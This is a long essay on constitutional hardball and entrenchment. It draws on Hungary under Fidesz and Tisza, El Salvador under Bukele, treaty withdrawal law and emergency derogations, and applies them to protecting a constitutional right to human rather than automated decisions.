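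Fishkin and Pozen claim that Republican officeholders have played hardball more often than Democrats since at least the mid-1990s, although both parties have done it. In *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, David Bernstein agrees that Republicans have played more of it but doubts the asymmetry. He objects to Fishkin and Pozen's use of government shutdowns as an example, since he blames both parties for them. Fishkin and Pozen answer in *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball* (2019) that hardball can take two sides without both playing it the same way. They also warn against treating every aggressive move as equally harmful to democracy. Jed Shugerman's *Hardball vs. Beanball*, whose title refers to the baseball pitch aimed at a batter's head, similarly tries to identify tactics that are fundamentally antidemocratic.

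*Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball* (Pozen 2019) proposes taking away the powers that tempt politicians to play hardball. Republican legislators in Colorado, Georgia and Texas had redrawn electoral districts in the middle of a decade, although by convention states redrew them only at its start. Pozen would have a neutral body draw the districts instead. California already had a neutral commission, but such a body is hard to keep when the other side doesn't have one. After Texas redrew its map again in 2025 to gain Republican seats, California's voters amended their constitution to set aside the commission's congressional map for three elections.

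### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and a small ally won about 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in Hungary's parliament. At the time, two-thirds of all members could amend the constitution. A provision added in 1995 also required four-fifths to approve the rules for preparing a new constitution, so that no camp could write one alone. But a two-thirds vote could repeal the four-fifths rule itself. Fidesz deleted the rule in July 2010 and adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011 without the support of any opposition party.

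Over the same period, Fidesz ended the opposition's say in nominating Constitutional Court judges, enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and restricted its power to review budget and tax laws after it had struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax.

The court still resisted for a while. Parliament had passed a set of "Transitional Provisions" separately from the Fundamental Law and declared them part of it, which would have prevented the court from reviewing them. In December 2012 the judges rejected this claim and annulled some of the provisions. Parliament responded in 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which wrote many of them into the Fundamental Law and allowed the court to review amendments only for whether parliament had followed the correct procedure. The court accepted the limit, according to Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026).

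Fidesz also entrenched its own policies. Hungary has "cardinal laws", statutes that only two-thirds of the members present can pass or change. They existed before 2010, but Fidesz extended them to matters such as the basic rules of the pension system, and passed several hundred of them. Molnár (2026), in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*, recalls Orbán's wish to tie the hands of the next ten governments.

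ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* reports that the new Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats with 53 per cent of the vote in April 2026. The electoral system, which Fidesz had designed in 2011, favoured whichever party came first. With 71 per cent of the seats, Tisza could change anything, but with 55 per cent it would have faced hundreds of laws it couldn't change and a court full of judges it hadn't chosen.

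Tisza amended the Fundamental Law twice within three months. The Sixteenth Amendment, adopted in June by 135 votes to 50, bars anyone who has served eight years as prime minister from holding the office again. Debrecen Sun's *Parliament votes* (2026) notes that years in office since 1990 count, which excludes Orbán. The Seventeenth, adopted in July, removed the president in a single sentence and set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended the terms of four of the fifteen. It passed by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to 24.hu's *Véget ér Sulyok Tamás államfői megbízatása* (2026).

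Tisza also used the Seventeenth Amendment to shorten the list of subjects that require a two-thirds majority, rather than repealing the cardinal laws one by one. CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* explains that the pension rules and some central bank matters now need only a simple majority. The bill as submitted also listed the creation of the data-protection authority, according to 24.hu's *Bizottságok, MNB, nemzeti lobogó* (2026). If Hungary had kept a right to a human decision in a cardinal law, an amendment like this could have left the right in force but allowed any later simple majority to repeal it. Tisza kept the two-thirds requirement for some subjects. 24.hu's *Bővülhet a vagyonvisszaszerzési hivatal hatásköre egy módosító javaslat szerint* (2026) reports that a committee restored it for the laws on farmland and national assets before the final vote.

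Opponents of the two amendments asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of them. In August 2026 the court refused, because Fidesz's own Fourth Amendment had left it no power to review an amendment's content. Several judges who agreed with the result still criticised the amendments. Péter Polt, the court's president and one of the four whom the age limit removed, dissented. He wanted the court to ask first whether the new provisions were truly constitutional rules, as it had done with the Transitional Provisions in 2012.

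By Tushnet's definition, Tisza was playing hardball too. Its defenders can say that Landau's term does not apply because Tisza was dismantling an undemocratic system. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), who work for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human-rights organisation, think the president's removal was justifiable but poorly explained (*Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*). They object more strongly to a new rule that bars people from parliament after twelve years as members, because the rule mostly affects the opposition. The government gave the public five days to comment on the draft amendment, although Hungarian law requires at least eight for ordinary bills (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary*, 2026).

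Tisza could also adopt a whole new constitution alone, but it has promised not to. On 4 December 2026 the government published a draft law on how to prepare one. A 40-member body would make proposals, with the governing party nominating ten members and the parliamentary opposition six. Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026) adds that the government would write the text and have to give detailed reasons for ignoring any of the body's proposals. Parliament would then vote on the text, and a referendum would follow, according to Infostart's *Kérdőíven és e-mailben is véleményezhető az alkotmányozás folyamata* (2026).

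A referendum would give the new constitution the popular approval that the 2011 one lacked. But a Hungarian referendum is valid only if more than half of eligible voters take part, so the opposition might defeat it by staying at home. *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026), an article in Magyar Nemzet, a daily sympathetic to Fidesz, raises the possibility of an invalid vote. Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026) reported in July that Tisza also wants to make a two-thirds majority harder to win. That would address the main weakness of Hungary's entrenchment, which is that a party with little more than half the votes can win the power to rewrite the constitution, as happened in 2010 and 2026.

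### El Salvador's two steps

El Salvador's constitution used to require one legislature to approve every amendment and the next to ratify it by a two-thirds vote. The constitution also forbade any amendment to its provisions on alternation in the presidency, which stopped presidents from serving consecutive terms.

On the day legislators from Nuevas Ideas, the party of El Salvador's President Nayib Bukele, took their seats in May 2021, they dismissed and replaced the five members of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Four months later the new judges ruled that Bukele could run again despite the constitution's ban on immediate re-election. In 2023 the legislature reduced its own size from 84 seats to 60 and changed the formula for allocating them. Bukele, whose campaign against gangs had made him very popular, won the February 2024 election with about 85 per cent of the vote, and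 his party and its allies took 57 of the 60 seats.

The outgoing legislature then approved a change to the amendment rule in late April 2024, days before its term ended, and the new legislature ratified it in January 2025. From then on, a single legislature could approve an amendment and ratify it by a three-quarters vote, with no election in between. The change followed the letter of the old procedure, which required two legislatures. But voters had already chosen the second legislature when the first one voted, so they had no chance to punish anyone for the proposal.

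On 31 July 2025 the legislature used the new procedure to allow indefinite re-election. It approved and ratified changes to five articles in one day, without debate. TRT Español's *Reforma histórica en El Salvador habilita a Bukele para la reelección indefinida* gives the vote as 57 to 3. The changes also lengthened the presidential term from five to six years, abolished the run-off and brought the next presidential election forward from 2029 to 2027. Radio Universidad de Chile's *Bukele consigue luz verde para su reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2025) reported that the opposition deputy Marcela Villatoro told the chamber that democracy had died that day.

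In La Opinión's *Pese a críticas, Nayib Bukele defiende reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2026), Bukele answers that a supermajority chosen by the voters amended the constitution, and that Canada, Germany and Japan don't limit terms either. But parliaments in those countries can remove a prime minister at any time, whereas a president normally stays for the whole term. His point about the voters is stronger, because hardly any elected government has had more popular support. Salbert (2026), in *Bukele busca 3º mandato após mudar regra que limitava reeleição*, calls him the favourite for the February 2027 election.

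### Ross's puzzle and double entrenchment

El Salvador's legislators used the constitution's amendment rule to change that same rule. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought such a change was, strictly speaking, logically impossible. His paper *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969) discusses section 88 of the Danish constitution, its amendment rule.

Suppose section 88 permits amendment only by procedure P, and Parliament follows P to replace section 88 with a section that permits amendment only by procedure Q. The new section could only get its validity from the old one, but the two contradict each other. Since a valid argument can't have a conclusion that contradicts its premise, the old section can't make the new one valid.

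To explain how Denmark could change section 88, Ross supposed that an unwritten rule stands above it. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that section 88 creates until that authority names a successor, and then obey the successor. H. L. A. Hart, who had discussed an earlier version of the argument in *Self-Referring Laws* (1964), saw no contradiction, because the old procedure applies until the change and the new one applies afterwards.

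On either view, a legislature that follows the amendment rule can loosen it. Ross's logic therefore doesn't protect the sample clause. Drafters have to write the protection into the text, which is the purpose of double entrenchment.

Double entrenchment would have stopped Fidesz from deleting Hungary's four-fifths rule in 2010, because deletion would itself have required four-fifths of parliament, or 309 of the 386 members, and Fidesz had only 263. But the rule covered only the preparation of a new constitution, so Fidesz could still have rewritten the old one article by article with a two-thirds majority. Hungary had done almost exactly that in 1989, when it turned a communist constitution into a democratic one by amendment.

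El Salvador's amendment rule already applied to itself, so loosening it required the full amendment procedure, but Bukele's party had the votes for that in both legislatures. Double entrenchment stops a majority that is large enough to change the amendment rule but too small to repeal the right, not one that is large enough to do both.

The exact threshold can therefore matter a lot. In 2004 the African National Congress won almost 70 per cent of the seats in South Africa's National Assembly, enough for most constitutional amendments but short of the 75 per cent needed to change the founding values. The party showed no sign of wanting to change them, so this doesn't prove that the threshold held anyone back. But Fidesz would also have fallen short of 75 per cent.

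### Defending the sample clause against each manoeuvre

Suppose a country has put the sample clause in its constitution, and repealing it requires a two-thirds vote in parliament and a referendum. The government wants machines to refuse benefits and order detentions. It has the votes in parliament but expects to lose the referendum.

If changing the amendment rule also takes a referendum, the government can't delete the referendum requirement first. Drafters who rely on an intervening election instead should specify that the election must come after the first vote, or a government could copy El Salvador's timing. They should also require a referendum to change the electoral law, because a party that can redesign elections may be able to give itself a supermajority.

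The government might also replace the whole constitution and leave the clause out. Spain's constitution allows a total revision only if two-thirds of each chamber approve it, an election follows, two-thirds of each new chamber approve it again, and it then passes a referendum. A similar rule would give the sample clause some protection, but a popular government could still win the referendum with a text that raised pensions and omitted the clause. Voters might approve that text for the pensions without wanting to lose the clause.

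A government that controls the courts may not need to amend the clause. To gain that control, it could lower the judges' retirement age, add seats, or move every case about the clause to a new court, much as Pakistan did with constitutional cases. Drafters can fix the number of judges and the retirement age in the constitution and apply any changes only to judges appointed later. These rules would have blocked Tisza's age limit as well as one set by a hostile government. A country recovering from a captured court would then have to wait years for its judges to retire, which is a serious drawback.

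A government can also turn the clause against the people it protects by withholding money and appointments. Under the clause, nobody loses a benefit without a human decision. If the government employs too few officials, people who already receive benefits keep them, but new applicants wait for years without a refusal they could challenge. The government can then blame the delay on the clause and campaign to repeal it.

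A government can also disable whoever enforces the right. In 2012 Hungary replaced its data-protection commissioner with a new authority, ending his six-year term about halfway through. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that cutting his term short broke EU law, and Hungary paid him compensation, but he didn't get his office back. An enforcement body for the sample clause would need a guaranteed minimum budget and members who stay in office until parliament appoints their successors. Otherwise a government could disable it by leaving its seats empty, as the Senate did with a Supreme Court seat when it refused to consider Garland's nomination.

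The last manoeuvre is to redefine the clause's words so that a machine's decision counts as a human's. Under Australia's Migration Act, the immigration minister can arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, which the minister "is taken to have" made. A similar statute could attribute every automated refusal to an identified official and deem her to have considered the case. Independent judges should reject this, as Hungary's did with the Transitional Provisions, but the government could then put the definition in the constitution. Defining a term is also easier to defend in public than repealing a right. The clause should therefore bar any law from treating a machine's result as a person's decision, and any amendment that defines the clause's terms should need the same votes as repeal.

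The word "decision" can weaken or strengthen a person's protection, depending on how a clause uses it. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian federal court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to release a man from interest on his tax debt. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. That reasoning could hurt people under Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to decisions, but it would help them under the sample clause, which forbids taking away a benefit without a decision.

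A government would do better to stretch the meaning of "decision". A minister might decide once that everyone whose case-mix index is below a certain number loses their care, and claim that the software only carries out her decision. The words "considered the case" make this harder to argue, since she has not considered anyone's case. But parliament could put the cut-off in a statute and argue that nobody decides anything when the law itself ends a benefit.

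That argument is hard to dismiss, because many ordinary laws work this way. When a child benefit ends at 18, no official can decide otherwise, and few people would want an official to have that power. The sample clause, read literally, would forbid such a rule. A court would probably allow an exception for fixed rules, but a government could then write an algorithm's entire scoring formula into a statute and claim the exception. Drafters could limit the exception to rules based on facts that anyone can check without judgment, such as a date of birth. Doug Straub's index would not qualify, because it depends on an assessor's view of what he can do and on someone's choice of how much each answer should count.

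## Treaties as a way to bind future governments

A government with a large enough majority can rewrite its country's constitution, but it can't rewrite a treaty unless the other member states agree. If a treaty contained the sample clause, a party like Fidesz couldn't delete it even with two-thirds of the seats in its national parliament. But it could withdraw the country from the treaty, which is often much easier than amending a constitution.

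### Why governments tie their successors' hands

The European Convention on Human Rights lets people take their own government to an international court in Strasbourg. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Moravcsik studied the negotiations of 1949 and 1950 to find out why governments agreed to this. He compared countries' positions on whether the court's authority should be compulsory and whether individuals should have an automatic right to complain. All six new democracies (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) wanted both. Of the seven long-established democracies, only Belgium did, and it agreed late. Britain and the Scandinavian countries took the same side as Greece and Turkey, whose democracies were unstable.

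Moravcsik explains this by what each government stood to gain. An international court restricts the present government as well as future ones, so it is worth accepting for a government that fears its successors, but not for one that expects democracy to continue anyway. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate, asked whether fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the murder of Giacomo Matteotti, a socialist deputy killed by fascists in 1924.

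Later statistical studies of more countries give this theory mixed support. Democratising states seem inclined to join the most demanding human-rights institutions, but other states' example and pressure may explain more ratifications than fear of a future government does. If Moravcsik is right, stable democracies would be lukewarm about a treaty on human decisions, even though many of them would find it easiest to comply.

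The convention failed to bind the kind of government it was meant to restrain. Army officers seized power in Greece in 1967. In December 1969, shortly before the Council of Europe was due to vote on suspending Greece, their government left the Council and gave notice that it was leaving the convention. The treaty had helped to expose torture by the regime, but the regime stayed in power for more than four years after it left. Greece rejoined in 1974, after the dictatorship fell.

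### How a treaty works inside a country

Ginsburg's *Locking in Democracy* describes several ways a treaty can make a government's promise more credible. Foreign monitors can tell voters things their own government would hide. A government that breaks the promise may lose money, trade or reputation abroad. A government can also hand a decision to an international body, so that its successors no longer control it. In 1946, for example, Italy promised Austria autonomy for the German-speaking people of South Tyrol. Austria could complain to the United Nations if Italy broke its word, and did so in 1960. A promise made only in Italy's constitution would not have given the minority a foreign ally with grounds to complain.

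In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons concentrates on how treaties affect domestic politics. Ratifying a treaty can put a neglected subject on the legislature's agenda, give people an argument to use in court, and encourage them to organise. She finds the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, because people in the former have less to gain from a treaty and people in the latter have little chance of enforcing it.

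Most of these channels need an active public. Monitors' reports achieve little if nobody can punish the government for what they reveal, and protests need people to join them. A court case needs only one claimant and an independent judge, but someone still has to carry out the ruling. Putting a subject on the agenda helps only if the government is willing to act on it. Only penalties imposed from abroad, and decisions handed to an international body, could constrain a ruler who has nothing to fear from his own population.

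Foreign governments have little reason to impose those costs over human rights, since a country's trading partners would lose nothing if it let machines sentence its prisoners. Schmidt found in *Damaged Relations* that in the seven years after a country left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer new agreements with it than before. Only exits from security and economic treaties harmed cooperation on other subjects.

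A treaty's force in court also depends on the country's constitution. Dutch courts must disregard a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty provision. American courts apply whichever of the two came later, so Congress could authorise machine sentencing in breach of an earlier treaty. The United States would still be bound to the other countries in the treaty, but a prisoner could no longer rely on it in an American court. Helfer's *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* describes a similar split after some withdrawals, when a treaty's obligations end in domestic law but continue internationally, or the reverse.

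### The law of leaving

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules on withdrawal. Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Many treaties let a state leave after a notice period of three months to a year. Few require reasons, and the notice is usually a letter of two or three paragraphs. Helfer (2010), in *Exiting Custom*, adds that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect.

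Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

Article 62 allows a state to leave if circumstances have fundamentally changed. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do. A government might argue that the arrival of machines far better than any official meets this test. But in 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a comparable argument from Hungary, which wanted to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary relied partly on new environmental knowledge, and the court said such developments were not completely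 unforeseen. The argument would be even weaker for a treaty on human decisions, because its drafters would have had better machines in mind.

These rules determine when a state's obligations end, but *Treaty Exit* points out that international law does not address how a state decides to leave. Fewer than 20 per cent of the 295 national constitutions that Ginsburg and his colleagues examined mentioned treaty exit. In practice, the executive usually acts alone.

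The United States normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but a president can withdraw without it. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. Presidents have since ended dozens of treaties on their own, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Courts elsewhere have been stricter. In 2017, British judges ruled that the government needed an act of Parliament before it could give notice of leaving the EU, and a South African court made the government revoke its notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court because parliament had not approved it.

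### How often states leave

States withdrew from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations 1,547 times between 1945 and 2004. Schmidt uses a narrower definition that excludes withdrawals coordinated among states, and counts 572 exits between 1945 and 2010. States deposited 74,255 ratifications over the same period, more than a hundred for each of these exits.

States also rarely withdraw from international organisations. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one departure rarely destroys an organisation, but several can. This record may be a poor guide to the near future, because in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations in a single memorandum.

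Low exit rates do not prove that treaties restrain governments. A government has little reason to leave a treaty that requires almost nothing of it or that it can ignore without consequences.

### A covenant with no exit

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, has no exit clause. North Korea tried to leave it in August 1997, after a UN human-rights body had criticised the country. The UN Secretary-General's office replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. That autumn the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, concluded in its General Comment 26 that no party may withdraw. The drafters had included an exit clause in the covenant's optional complaints procedure, so the committee reasoned that they had deliberately left one out of the covenant itself. It added that the rights belong to the people living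 in a territory, who keep them when their government changes.

North Korea later resumed reporting to the committee and was still legally bound by the covenant. But the covenant did almost nothing for the people in the country's political prison camps. A UN inquiry estimated in 2014 that the camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people.

States can also remain party to the covenant but drop the means of enforcing it. Jamaica did this in January 1998, when it left the complaints procedure after prisoners on death row had used it to challenge their treatment.

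Since no state can leave the covenant, supporters of a right to a human decision could look for that right in its existing text. Article 9 requires the authorities to bring anyone arrested on a criminal charge promptly before "a judge or other officer authorized by law to exercise judicial power". The committee could interpret "judge" and "officer" to mean human beings, which would protect part of the sample clause without a new treaty. However, its interpretations do not formally bind states, and Shany warns against relying too heavily on courts and expert bodies to stretch old treaties to cover AI.

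Langford gives a reason to doubt this reading in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*. He argues that courts and benefit offices have always been systems of rules, institutions and people, and that the law should try to reduce harm whether a person or a machine causes it. On this view, a machine that made fewer mistakes than human judges might satisfy the right to a fair trial. Existing treaties would help Doug Straub even less, because the right to social security is in a separate covenant, which the United States has signed but never ratified.

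### Turkey and the landmine treaty

The Istanbul Convention is a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women. Turkey's parliament approved it with no votes against, and in 2012 Turkey became the first country to ratify it. On 20 March 2021, Turkey's official gazette published a decision by President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to leave. The convention requires about three months' notice, and Turkey's membership ended on 1 July. Parliament never voted on the withdrawal. The country's highest administrative court upheld the decision in 2022 by three votes to two.

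Five European countries left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in a more democratic way. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five feared an attack by Russia, and their parliaments had approved withdrawal by large majorities. The treaty requires six months' notice, so all five had left by the end of February 2026.

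Under the same treaty, a state that is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends must remain a member until the conflict ends. This prevented Ukraine, which Russia had already invaded, from leaving as its neighbours did. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Several other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they had no practical way to stop Ukraine from using mines.

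The rule therefore bound Ukraine, which was already at war, more tightly than it bound the countries that were preparing for one. A treaty that required human decisions in war would face the same difficulty, because states that expected to need autonomous weapons could leave before a conflict began.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, Britain, the United States and Israel were among the first to sign. A state becomes a party only by ratifying the convention, which needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, to enter into force.

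The convention doesn't contain a right to a human decision. It requires parties to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" for AI systems, but doesn't specify that a person must do the overseeing. Where a system significantly affects human rights, parties must provide effective procedural safeguards, and the official commentary gives human review, before or after a decision, as an example. People must also be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially influenced. These rules could have given Straub's family a better explanation of his index, but not an official who was free to depart from it.

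The convention binds private companies less directly than public bodies, because each party may either apply its provisions to companies or address the risks they create in other ways. It also has a broad exception for national security. The parties supervise one another through regular meetings, and the convention creates no court.

A party can leave at any time by notifying the Council's Secretary General. The withdrawal takes effect after about three months, as it did when Turkey left the Istanbul Convention, so a government elected in May could take its country out of the treaty by the autumn.

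Another Council of Europe treaty, the 2018 update to its data-protection convention, comes closer to the sample clause. It would protect a person from significant decisions based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". But this wording could allow a machine to decide as long as someone, or perhaps even the machine, considered what the person had said.

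### The talks on autonomous weapons

The strongest demand for human decisions in international law concerns killing. Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them.

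States have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) notes.

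The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee vote the month before. Both reactions are reasonable. The talks are progressing, since the experts had agreed on elements of an instrument before the conference, but the states with the most advanced weapons have made no commitments.

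If the talks produce a binding protocol, leaving it will be fairly slow. The 1980 convention requires a year's notice, and a state that is at war when the year ends remains bound until the fighting stops. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the consensus rule. Canada did this for landmines after the parties to the 1980 convention agreed only on weak limits in 1996. The resulting treaty was much stricter, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

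### An exit clause for the sample clause

The usual three months' notice would undo much of the benefit of putting the sample clause in a treaty. Drafters could add a stricter rule, such as this one:

> A party may give notice of withdrawal only if two-thirds of its legislature approve, and two-thirds approve again after a general election called since the first vote. Withdrawal takes effect five years after notice, but not while the party is at war or under a state of emergency. No party may suspend this treaty.

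The two votes would prevent a president from withdrawing from the treaty alone, as Erdoğan did. Because Article 54 of the Vienna Convention requires states to follow a treaty's own exit rules, a withdrawal notice without those votes would be invalid internationally, even if the country's courts accepted it. Argentina's constitution already has a similar rule. It gives certain human-rights treaties constitutional rank and lets the president withdraw from them only with the approval of two-thirds of all members of each chamber.

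With five years' notice, most countries would hold another election before the treaty stopped applying, and a new government could cancel the withdrawal. The rule on emergencies would also reverse the usual incentive to declare one, because doing so would extend the government's obligations. The ban on suspension would settle in advance whether a government could suspend the treaty, a question Ukraine raised about the landmine treaty.

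All this would make states more reluctant to join. Governments accept many treaties partly because they know they can leave, and a legislature might reasonably refuse to bind itself to a rule about technology for most of a decade. Drafters could reduce this problem by requiring a conference every ten years at which two-thirds of the parties could amend the treaty. If machines proved better at some decisions, the parties could then change the rule together without having to leave.

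Even a strict exit clause does not stop a government from staying in the treaty and ignoring it. The treaty could deter that only if breaking it meant losing something the government wants. For example, if Britain leaves the European Convention on Human Rights, its trade and cooperation agreement with the EU lets the EU end the agreement's whole part on police and judicial cooperation from the day Britain's departure takes effect. A treaty could similarly make access to foreign markets or advanced computer chips depend on keeping human judges. That threat could affect even a ruler who no longer needed his own population, provided he still needed imports and the states supplying them were willing to stop.

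## Emergency powers and national security exceptions

A government that can't repeal the sample clause, or leave a treaty containing it, may still be able to suspend it. The clause stays in the constitution, but officials can lawfully ignore it until the suspension ends. Nine out of ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. A suspension may last a few days or several years, as in Kuwait since 2024.

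### The tests for derogation

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to derogate only in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. The measures must not breach the state's other international obligations or discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The state must tell the UN Secretary-General which provisions it has suspended and why, and report again when the suspension ends. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a similar test, but it does not expressly require the state to proclaim the emergency and has no separate ban on discrimination.

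Both treaties list rights that no emergency can suspend. The covenant's list includes the rights to life, freedom of thought and religion, and recognition as a person before the law, as well as the bans on torture, slavery, retroactive criminal punishment and imprisonment for debt. The shorter European list includes the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war) and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment. Later protocols add bans on the death penalty and on trying someone twice for the same offence.

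Neither list includes personal liberty or a fair trial, the two rights closest to the sample clause. The UN Human Rights Committee filled part of this gap in its 2001 General Comment 29, reasoning that the rule of law requires the fundamentals of a fair trial even in an emergency. Only a court may convict someone of a crime, and a detained person must always be able to ask a court to rule without delay on whether the detention is lawful. If "court" means human judges, this protects the part of the sample clause that concerns imprisonment, but it does not help someone who loses a job or a benefit.

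A government could suspend a new treaty right to a human decision unless the treaty's drafters said otherwise, but it would struggle to show that suspension was strictly necessary. The right wouldn't stop the state from detaining anyone, so the government would have to prove that it lacked people to make the decisions.

International courts usually accept a government's claim that an emergency exists, although they often find fault with particular measures. National courts can be stricter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the government by eight to one, partly because British suspects who posed the same threat stayed free. Parliament replaced the detention power the next year.

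### Which governments derogate, and for how long

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, in *Emergency and Escape* (2011), collected 586 derogations by 33 states from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European and American human-rights conventions. Peru alone filed 264, largely because its constitution limits each emergency to 60 days, so their statistical analysis records only whether a state derogated in a given year. Between 1977 and 2007 there were 1,193 cases of a treaty member having an emergency in a given year, and only about a fifth of eligible states derogated.

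Stable democracies, and countries whose courts could review the executive, were the most likely to file a formal notice of derogation. Hafner-Burton and colleagues explain that these governments have voters and judges to persuade, and can use the notice to show them that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. Governments that nobody can hold to account have little reason to file one, because they can simply violate the right. The absence of a derogation is therefore poor evidence that a right still operates.

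The level of political violence predicted how long derogations lasted, but democracy and judicial review by themselves did not. Five stable democracies whose courts had the power to rule against the executive (Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom) derogated for five or more consecutive years. The measure of judicial review covers only whether judges had this power, not whether they were willing to use it.

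The pattern may not hold for every type of emergency. *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of derogations during Covid-19, finds that democracies did not stand out in the same way. Guatemala filed 18 derogation notices and Peru 17. States that imposed emergency measures without derogating were more likely to discriminate and to set no time limit.

### How the design of emergency rules matters

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2018), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, score national constitutions on six elements of their emergency rules and sort them into six types. In *Emergencies* (2022), a later study of natural disasters, they found that the easier it is to declare an emergency, the more basic rights suffer. More people also died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more advantages. Their preferred explanation is that governments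 use disasters as a pretext for gaining power, though badly governed countries may also be more likely to adopt such constitutions.

*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of terrorism and emergency declarations in 79 countries, found that repression rose substantially once a government had declared an emergency. Governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to object.

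Governments also break their own emergency rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common in autocracies and where a second chamber of parliament had to approve. Perhaps governments that expect to lose that vote skip it, in which case a stricter rule would sometimes lead to a breach instead of restraint. But Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, report signs that constitutional rules constrain even governments that took power in a military coup.

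### El Salvador since March 2022

On paper, El Salvador has one of the strictest time limits on suspending rights. Article 30 of its constitution caps a suspension at 30 days. The legislature may extend it for another 30 days by a new decree if the original circumstances continue. Otherwise the rights return automatically.

On 27 March 2022, after gangs killed 62 people in a single day, El Salvador's legislature declared a state of exception. On 24 November 2026 it approved the 57th extension by 57 votes to 1, according to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). That extension runs until 26 December.

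El Salvador's constitutional court had already ruled that Article 30 allows successive extensions of the state of exception, provided they are reasonable, according to Infobae's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba nueva prórroga del Régimen de Excepción en El Salvador* (2026). The case dates from 2020, before President Bukele's party replaced the judges, so this reading did not come from a captured court.

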